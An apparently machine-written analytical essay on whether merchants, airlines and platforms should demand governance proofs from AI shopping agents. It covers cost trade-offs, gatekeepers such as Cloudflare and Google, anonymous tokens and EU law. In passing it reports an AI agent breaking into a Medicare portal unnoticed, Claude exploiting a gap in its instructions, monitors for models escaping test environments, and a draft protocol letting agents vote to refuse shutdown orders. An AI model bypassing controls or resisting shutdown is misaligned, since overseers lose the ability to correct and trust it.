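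These two companies can be strict because customers already visit them directly. Other merchants have more to gain from agents. Shopify offers authenticated agents higher rate limits, and lastminute.com and Frasers have taken part in Visa's agent purchases. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, shopping was Muse's most common use, purchases averaged over $200, and 10 million people in the United States downloaded the app in 40 days.

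A small shop that refused Muse could lose those purchases to a competitor. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites rose 805% in the year to Black Friday 2025. The article is by the head of an identity company, which would benefit from demand for agent checks, and the figure doesn't show how many visits were from agents that could buy something. Even so, many merchants will want to accept this traffic while it is growing.

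EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* took the August ruling as a sign that merchants will have less choice. That seems right for agents like Comet, which work inside a customer's browser, because a merchant can't easily tell them from people.

### When a demand for proof would pay

An illustrative example makes the trade-off clearer. All the figures are invented. A shop receives 10,000 orders a month from agents and makes $4 on each good order. One order in 100 is bad, and each bad order costs $80. The shop's monthly profit from agents is

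(9,900 × $4) − (100 × $80) = $31,600

Now suppose the shop demands proof of governance. This halves the rate of bad orders, but the shop loses 30% of all its agent orders because some operators can't comply. It has 7,000 orders left, of which 35 are bad:

(6,965 × $4) − (35 × $80) = $25,060

The demand costs the shop $6,540 a month, even though it works as intended. The shop gives up 2,935 good orders, worth $11,740, to avoid 65 bad ones. The demand therefore breaks even when a bad order costs

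$11,740 ÷ 65 ≈ $181

The shop could also refuse all agents. If none of those customers bought anything by other means, it would make nothing from them.

| Cost of each bad order | Accept all agents | Demand proof | Refuse all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $31,600 | $25,060 | $0 |
| $400 | −$400 | $13,860 | $0 |
| $800 | −$40,400 | −$140 | $0 |

If a bad order costs $800, demanding proof saves the shop more than $40,000 compared with accepting every agent, but refusing all agents saves slightly more. Demanding proof is the best of the three choices only when a bad order costs between about $181 and $796. In that range, bad orders cost enough to justify losing some customers, but not all of them.

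The results depend heavily on how many orders the shop loses. If it lost only 10%, the break-even cost would fall from $181 to about $69. The example also leaves out what the shop spends on checking proofs, which would raise the break-even cost.

With these assumptions, a bad order has to cost at least about 45 times the profit on a good one for demanding proof to be profitable. If a merchant made $20 on a $200 purchase (roughly the average Meta reported for Muse), a bad order would have to cost about $903, more than four times the price of the goods. A chargeback and a lost parcel would rarely cost that much, so an ordinary shop would have little reason to demand proof.

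The services most likely to demand proof first are those where one bad request can lose hundreds of times what a good one earns. A bank that earns $2 on a transfer could lose $20,000 if the money goes to the wrong account. A data company could face a large claim if it released confidential records to an agent that had no right to them. Banks and data companies also tend to know their customers, so they can explain the requirement in advance.

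An airline might demand proof for refunds to new cards long before it does for ticket sales, because refusing a refund request loses no sale. It can ask the passenger to use the website or phone an employee instead, though this takes employees' time and annoys some passengers.

Services that handle fare searches, grocery orders or public information would be the last to demand proof, if they did at all, because each bad request does them little harm and customers can easily go elsewhere. Merchants' behavior fits this pattern fairly well, except that the largest marketplace refuses agents for reasons that have little to do with bad orders.

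### Which operators could comply

At $80 per bad order, the shop in the example would profit from demanding proof only if it lost less than about 12% of its agent orders, so operators that could supply proof would have to account for at least about 88% of those orders. That share could be easier to reach if a few large companies ran most of the agents, because the shop would need to persuade only a handful of them.

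Large operators already run some checks they could build on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic could add a signed receipt to a check like this without much difficulty. But this check protects Anthropic's own tests, and the description includes no step for sending the result to an outside service.

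Most operators still lack a common format for such proof, and even identification is patchy. PYMNTS reported in June that the systems needed to verify an agent's identity and permissions didn't yet exist at scale. NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for agents in February, but software that thousands of operators have installed is still a long way off.

Some operators can identify their agents but choose not to. If Perplexity had identified its Comet agent with the User-Agent string Amazon wanted, Amazon could have blocked the agent the same day. An operator has little reason to supply evidence that will only help a service refuse its agent. A service that wants proof would need to promise and deliver something in return, such as access to refunds or higher limits.

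The Ninth Circuit's ruling may make this harder. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor conclude from it that operators should avoid connecting their own computers directly to other companies' sites. An operator that follows this advice will run its agents on customers' laptops and phones. Requests from those devices look more like requests from people, and the airline can't ask a large cloud company to vouch for the building that houses the machine. A design that reduces an operator's legal risk in the United States could therefore weaken the proof the operator can offer.

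An operator might also supply proof for its products and still cause harm with other agents. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal research agent that OpenAI's customers never used, so even perfect proof attached to every request from OpenAI's public agents would not have made the portal safer.

Enough operators can sign their requests that an airline could expect signatures from the largest ones, but very few could supply proof of a policy check today. An airline could probably get that proof from two or three big operators under a contract. If it demanded the proof from every operator next month, it would refuse nearly every agent.

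### Relying on the proof

A service that receives a proof still has to decide how much to trust it. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to worry about the operators rather than the cryptography, which is the strongest part of the proof.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into the portal. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that other organisations should assume they can't see such behaviour either, unless they monitor what their agents do while running. If an operator doesn't know that one of its agents is bypassing its controls, it can in good faith sign false statements about those controls.

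Anthropic's instructions to Claude in the Philadelphia exercise had a gap that probably seemed unimportant until Claude found a police form. A service that accepts proof of an operator's policy check is exposed to similar gaps in the operator's policy. The service can reduce this risk by writing the policy itself, but then it has to foresee such problems, and Anthropic didn't foresee this one despite knowing its own model much better than a service would.

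A service needs a legal way to enforce its demand for proof, and some legal protection if it relies on a proof that turns out to be wrong.

In the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, the hacking law is now a poor way to enforce a demand against agents like Comet. Contract law may work better, but Amazon's message to Muse's users relied on terms that customers had accepted, and a shop has little to gain from suing its own customers. The shop would be in a stronger position if the agent's operator had also signed an agreement with it.

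A service that relies on a proof and makes a mistake has little protection. US banks that rely on another firm's identity check can avoid blame if they meet certain conditions, but airlines and shops have no similar rule for agents. If an airline pays a fraudulent refund because it accepted a valid proof, it normally bears the loss, and any claim against the operator depends on their contract, if they have one.

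EU law provides part of the legal basis for such proof. Birch argues that registering an agent with a card network doesn't provide legally recognised proof of who is behind the agent and what that person authorised. He sees a possible answer in eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identification and signatures, which have applied since 2016. Under these rules, courts presume that data with a qualified electronic seal came from the organisation named in the seal and hasn't been changed since. An airline could use this presumption to stop an operator from denying that it sent a decision receipt. The presumption doesn't cover whether the receipt is accurate or the policy is good.

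So an airline can reasonably use proof as one piece of evidence, especially from an operator it has a contract with. But proof alone doesn't yet make it safe to pay a $640 refund to a stranger's card. The operator could cover that risk by promising in a contract to repay any refund its check should have stopped. If the operator is solvent, that promise would protect the airline better than the proof, which would mainly help the two companies work out whose mistake it was.

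## Who would issue the proofs and the risk of a few gatekeepers

An airline that accepts proof from agents has to decide whose signatures to trust. It could judge every operator, program and policy itself, but most services would probably use a list that somebody else keeps. If thousands of services use the same list, whoever keeps it can shut an agent out of all of them at once.

### Where control could collect

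Three kinds of people might have trouble getting onto such a list: a developer with a small travel-assistant company, a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent at home, and a traveller who doesn't want companies recording what their agent does. Each point of control would affect them differently:

| What somebody controls | Who controls it now | Small developer | Hobbyist | Traveller who wants privacy |
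|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks for many websites | Cloudflare, Akamai, Vercel and Amazon | Can lose access to many sites at once | Has no well-known name to sign with, so sites may treat the agent as an unknown bot | Has to choose an agent that names its operator |
| Directories of agents that pay by card | Visa and Mastercard | Can use an ordinary checkout, but without the benefits of the agent programmes | Can enter a card number, but fraud controls may stop the payment | Has to give the network a record of spending limits as well as purchases |
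| Keys behind hardware attestation | Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon | Has to rent or buy a supported machine | Has nobody to vouch for the building | May have to move the agent from a laptop to a company's server |
| The list of approved policies | Nobody yet on the open web | May have to pay for tests | May need a new approval after changing the code | May have to accept a policy that requires detailed logs |

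The companies that check signatures are the most immediate concern, because they already filter a large share of web traffic. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, according to *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post by Lee and Becker on the company's blog. If an agent visits five websites chosen at random, the chance that at least one uses Cloudflare is about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Website owners can still choose which agents to admit, but many will keep the default settings.

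### Google's plan to check browsers

In 2023, Google proposed something similar for people's browsers. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) described in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* how a website could ask a third party, called an attester, whether a visitor's device was trustworthy. They hoped this would help websites detect fake advertising clicks, cheating in games and malicious copies of banking apps. Websites already look for such abuse by fingerprinting devices, which means collecting enough details about a device to recognise it again, and a short signed verdict from an attester would reveal less.

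The check would have worked like this:

1. The web page asks the attester for a token and supplies a hash tied to the visitor's request.
2. The attester, which would usually come with the operating system, judges the device and signs its verdict together with the hash.
3. The browser sends the token to the website's server. The server checks the signature and the hash, and decides whether to trust that attester.

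The hash would have stopped a thief from reusing the token for another request, which a minimal Web Bot Auth signature doesn't do. The token also wouldn't have contained a permanent device identifier.

Wiser and colleagues recognised that websites might use these tokens to exclude browsers or operating systems they disliked. They considered a "holdback", in which a small percentage of eligible devices would send no token to a given site. With a 5% holdback, a website that required tokens would turn away 5% of visitors with eligible devices, which would discourage websites from requiring them. But a holdback would make the system useless for decisions that need an answer every time, such as whether to pay a refund.

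The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argued in *WEI?* that many websites would accept losing those visitors. It also pointed out that Google would have a conflict of interest in choosing the percentage, since a small holdback would help it verify more advertising clicks while a large one would mainly help competing browsers. EFF's broader objection was that people should control what information their computers give others. It wanted to keep remote attestation off the web but not ban it entirely, and thought it might be useful for checking voting machines.

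Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the proposal because it "contradicts our principles and vision for the Web". Mozilla holds that any browser that follows the common standards is part of the web, so nobody should need a company's approval to build one.

Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argued that if a token confirmed only that a trusted device was involved, an attacker could buy one such device and use it to make tokens for many other machines. To prevent that, the attester would have to limit how many tokens each device could make. To catch cheating in games, it would also have to vouch for the browser and probably the operating system, so a more effective check would exclude people who build or modify their own software.

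In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal and said it would remove the code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It kept a narrower experiment for web pages shown inside Android apps. Thomas Claburn, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), noted that Apple already had its own system, Private Access Tokens. He considered it arguably less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's Safari browser than Chrome.

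The same objections could apply to agents. An assistant like Perplexity's Comet runs in the customer's own browser, so a website that demanded evidence about the assistant's software might also be demanding evidence about the customer's computer.

### Phones that fail Google's check

Google runs a comparable check for Android apps, called Play Integrity. It lets an app check with Google whether it is running on a genuine device with a version of Android that Google has certified. The company behind the app decides what to do with the result, and some companies refuse to serve devices that fail.

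GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused operating system based on Android. In a discussion titled *it might actually be over*, its developers wrote that many Uber and Lyft drivers suddenly had to stop using it when those companies banned it, though Uber seems to have allowed it again later. The developers called Play Integrity a disaster for them even though only a tiny portion of apps use it. That makes sense, because a driver who can't open the app they work with has to change phones or operating systems.

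In a complaint to the European Commission, *I sent this email to ec-dma@ec.europea.eu*, a user argued that Play Integrity also disadvantages /e/ and iodéOS, two European operating systems. The user wrote that a device can pass only if it has various Google apps preinstalled, and that this requirement has nothing to do with security.

GrapheneOS calls Play Integrity "insecure and anti-competitive" and recommends Android's standard hardware attestation instead. The phone's hardware reports which key signed the operating system, and the app's company checks that key against its own list of accepted keys. GrapheneOS publishes its keys so that companies can add them. An app can therefore check a phone's software without letting Google decide which systems are acceptable.

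But each company has to approve each system separately. If 1,000 apps used this check, the makers of five alternative systems would need 5,000 approvals in total. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy-focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS doesn't think asking every app for permission is the right solution.

Companies in the EU are promoting Unified Attestation as a rival to Google's check. A shared list could save the makers of alternative systems a lot of work, but a second issuer is little help to people who don't trust either one. GrapheneOS, for example, rejects Unified Attestation as no better than Google's check and has asked app developers to boycott it.

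Regulators haven't publicly ordered Google to change Play Integrity. GrapheneOS says it has discussed the matter with the European Commission several times, but "nothing was achieved so far". *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team* reproduces the Commission's reply to a user's complaint. The Commission's staff wrote that they were "carefully assessing" the conduct of large platforms and would take the complaint into account, but they announced no action.

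### The argument over Cloudflare's list

The same argument arose over AI agents in August 2025, when Cloudflare introduced its signed-agents category. The first four entries were ChatGPT's agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that run browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Others could apply through a form. Cloudflare argued that "websites need to know what tools are interacting with them" and that website owners wanted easier ways to admit particular agents while blocking bad actors.

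Jordi Montes, a programmer who built a payment service for agents, saw the list as a demand for permission. In a post quoted in The Torment Nexus' *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, he asked, "Do you register with Google, Amazon or Microsoft to use the web?" He said developers were being told to "Get on their list or get treated like a trespasser". Montes agreed that agents need some form of identity, but he wanted protocols that could prove it without depending on any one company. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised similar concerns.

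Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepted that signed requests solve a real problem. He objected to Cloudflare both judging agents and controlling their access, an arrangement he called "great for their business moat".

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the signed-agents category. It sells Browser Rendering, a remote browser that agents can use, and put it in the category, while also setting the admission rules for competitors such as Browserbase. It included two competitors in its first group, and its commercial interest doesn't mean it has treated any of them unfairly.

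Goose's developers welcomed the system, saying that it lets websites trust Goose "while preserving what makes it unique". But the system may be difficult to use for people who run Goose entirely on their own computers. A developer can't include a secret signing key in free software, because anyone who downloaded the software could copy the key. Each user would need a separate key, or the requests would have to go through a company that holds one.

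The list became more important in July 2026. Lee and Becker explained that Cloudflare would continue to block unverified bots by default and would stop admitting verified ones automatically. From 15 September, websites joining Cloudflare would also block agents by default on pages with advertisements. Owners can change these settings. The rules also affect large companies, because a website that blocks AI training would block Google's main crawler as long as Google uses it for both search and training.

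According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot has to identify itself honestly and behave well to become verified. Good behaviour includes following a site's published rules for crawlers and making a reasonable number of requests. These conditions are sensible, but a rejected applicant has to contact customer support to find out why. Cloudflare can also remove a service that hasn't fixed its security vulnerabilities. A hobbyist might give up over problems that a large company could assign staff to handle.

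Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across many websites "a deterrent with teeth". They want a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less". But a mistaken rejection would be very damaging, because it would apply across the same websites. They acknowledge that their system may not work "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

The Torment Nexus takes Cloudflare's good intentions seriously but still raises concerns about giving it this much power. It cites Cloudflare's decision to stop serving Kiwi Farms, a forum known for abuse. Chief executive Matthew Prince made that decision even though he called it "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with".

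### Keys and lists that anyone can publish

Operators can avoid a gatekeeper by publishing their own keys, which Web Bot Auth lets them do without registering anywhere. The March 2026 draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026) also considers a public list of keys, but notes that someone would have to control what goes on it.

Publishing a key doesn't oblige any website to accept it. A small developer can build a reputation by signing every request, but not with a website that admits only well-known operators. The draft also offers little to people who want privacy. Meunier and Major write that an agent should use another protocol to avoid identifying itself. A hobbyist who is an agent's only user would also find it hard to follow their rule against keys tied to one person.

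Competing registries could help more. Cloudflare says it wants "an open ecosystem of curators that website operators can trust". A consumer group could list agents that protect privacy, and an open-source foundation could vouch for community projects. An agent that Cloudflare rejected could still access websites that used another list.

This works only if websites use the smaller lists. An airline gains very little by evaluating a list of 40 hobbyists' agents if Cloudflare's list already covers nearly all its automated customers. The airline would also have to set its own rules for Cloudflare's filter, which might otherwise block a hobbyist's agent before the airline could check the smaller list.

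### Tokens that hide who is asking

Anonymous credentials address the privacy problem by letting an agent show that an issuer approved it without revealing which agent it is. The best-known system is Privacy Pass, which Apple's Private Access Tokens are based on.

One version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N, and the numbers are chosen so that raising something to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original. The agent gets and spends a token as follows:

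1. It picks a random token t and another random number r, and sends the issuer t × rᵉ. The r hides the token.
2. The issuer checks that the agent qualifies, for example that its account is in good standing. It then raises the number it received to the power d, which gives tᵈ × r.
3. The agent divides by r. This leaves tᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token.
4. The agent gives the airline t and tᵈ. The airline raises tᵈ to the power e, confirms that the result is t, and makes sure nobody has already spent that token.

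For example, let N be 33, e be 3 and d be 7, and suppose the agent picks t = 5 and r = 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The agent divides by 2 to get 14. The airline computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the token is valid. The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the airline sees only 5 and 14, so they couldn't work out which agent spent the token by comparing their records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

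An issuer could give each approved user 100 tokens a day, so that nobody could flood a website with requests. The privacy-conscious traveller could then search fares without being tracked. Cloudflare also supports this approach, and has written that "control should remain with the client" and that anonymous credentials are key to protecting privacy. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that Cloudflare's goal is proving "behavior without proving identity".

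But the issuer still decides who gets tokens. If it gives them only to people with approved devices, GrapheneOS users may be no better off. Educated Guesswork considers Private Access Tokens bad for this reason, though less bad than Google's abandoned plan. Anonymity also makes it harder to correct the issuer's mistakes. Wiser and colleagues objected that a website can't tell the issuer which tokens went to abusive visitors, so the issuer may never learn that its checks are failing.

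### A legal right to apply

The law could instead require a gatekeeper to admit anyone who meets certain conditions, as European open-banking law does for licensed companies. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a decision that the European Commission issued to Google on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. The decision is legally binding but can be challenged in court, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

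Google must give competing AI assistants free access to 11 Android features. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google can require certification for five sensitive ones, including the ability to operate other apps through the screen. Both Google and independent organisations will be able to certify assistants. Applications open by 1 May 2027, and the certifier must assess each application within four weeks.

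Critics disagree about whether this leaves Google with too much power or too little. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google defines the detailed conditions, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and chooses who hears appeals. One condition, being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", is too vague for the Commission to test easily, so Google could use it to delay a rival to its own assistant, Gemini.

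Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android security at Google, make the opposite complaint in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They object that outside certifiers could approve apps "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", and they want Google to have the final say over approving, suspending and revoking certificates. Both accounts could be right if Google approves the certifiers but doesn't review the apps they certify.

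Google has a good argument for some control, because it sees attacks across many phones and people will blame it if a certified assistant steals their data. But it competes with the assistants it would be judging. A reasonable compromise would let Google suspend an assistant quickly in an emergency, then require Google to justify the suspension to someone it didn't appoint.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also say the decision requires a way for users to give an uncertified app powers such as screen control. They fear scammers will talk people into using it. This option may be the most valuable part of the decision for hobbyists, because they could run their own agents without anyone's approval. An airline is unlikely to offer the same option for refunds, because the customer would be risking the airline's money.

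The decision also covers only Android features, so it doesn't give a certified assistant the right to shop on Amazon or request a refund from an airline's website. A similar law for websites would have to define a compliant agent and establish who pays for any losses it causes. European open banking rules cover losses partly by requiring insurance, which a small company might be able to afford but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

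### Several authorities instead of one

A single issuer can also fail because somebody hacks it or its servers go down. Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, the draft that would have regional authorities approve agents' actions, has several defences against this:

- At least two regions have to agree to high-risk approvals, and the regions check one another's logs every hour.
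- If an agent can't reach its own region's authority, it connects to another and performs only a restricted set of actions.
- Agents in the highest risk tiers have to run on at least two different kinds of protected hardware, so breaking one isn't enough.
- High-risk agents can vote to ignore a suspicious order from an authority, such as one to shut down a hospital. If more than 75% reject it, they switch to restricted mode and alert a board of human reviewers.

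These measures would make the system harder to hack or disable, but the vote is risky because it gives agents a way to disobey a legitimate order. If the same flaw affected 80 agents in a group of 100, those 80 could outvote the rest and refuse to shut down.

The design also does very little to protect operators from exclusion. An operator can appeal to an independent review board, but until the board rules in its favor, cloud companies would deny it service and internet providers would block its agents. By contrast, an operator that Cloudflare rejects can still reach websites that don't use Cloudflare. The five regional authorities all depend on a single master key, which Aylward would keep offline. If they also apply the same rules, a small developer rejected by one would probably be rejected by the others.

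### Honest newcomers and dishonest ones

Making proofs easier to get helps honest newcomers and dishonest ones alike. Suppose three independent registries each wrongly reject 10% of honest operators and wrongly accept 5% of dishonest ones. An airline could use them in different ways:

| The airline's rule | Honest operators it shuts out | Dishonest operators it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Use one registry | 10% | 5% |
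| Accept a listing in any of the three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Require a listing in all three | 27.1% | About 0.01% |

Accepting proof from any one of the three registries nearly eliminates wrongful exclusion but almost triples the share of dishonest operators who get in. The real increase could be larger, because dishonest operators will look for the most careless registry. Requiring proof from all three lets in fewer dishonest operators but wrongly excludes more honest ones, and it would be hardest on small developers, who would have to pay for three applications.

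An airline could apply different rules to different requests. It could let any agent search fares with an anonymous token, let any operator with a self-published key buy tickets, and reserve the strict rule for refunds to new cards. It could also let a new operator request small refunds and raise the limit as the operator's record improved. A patient thief could build up a good record too, so the limit should never exceed what the airline can afford to lose.
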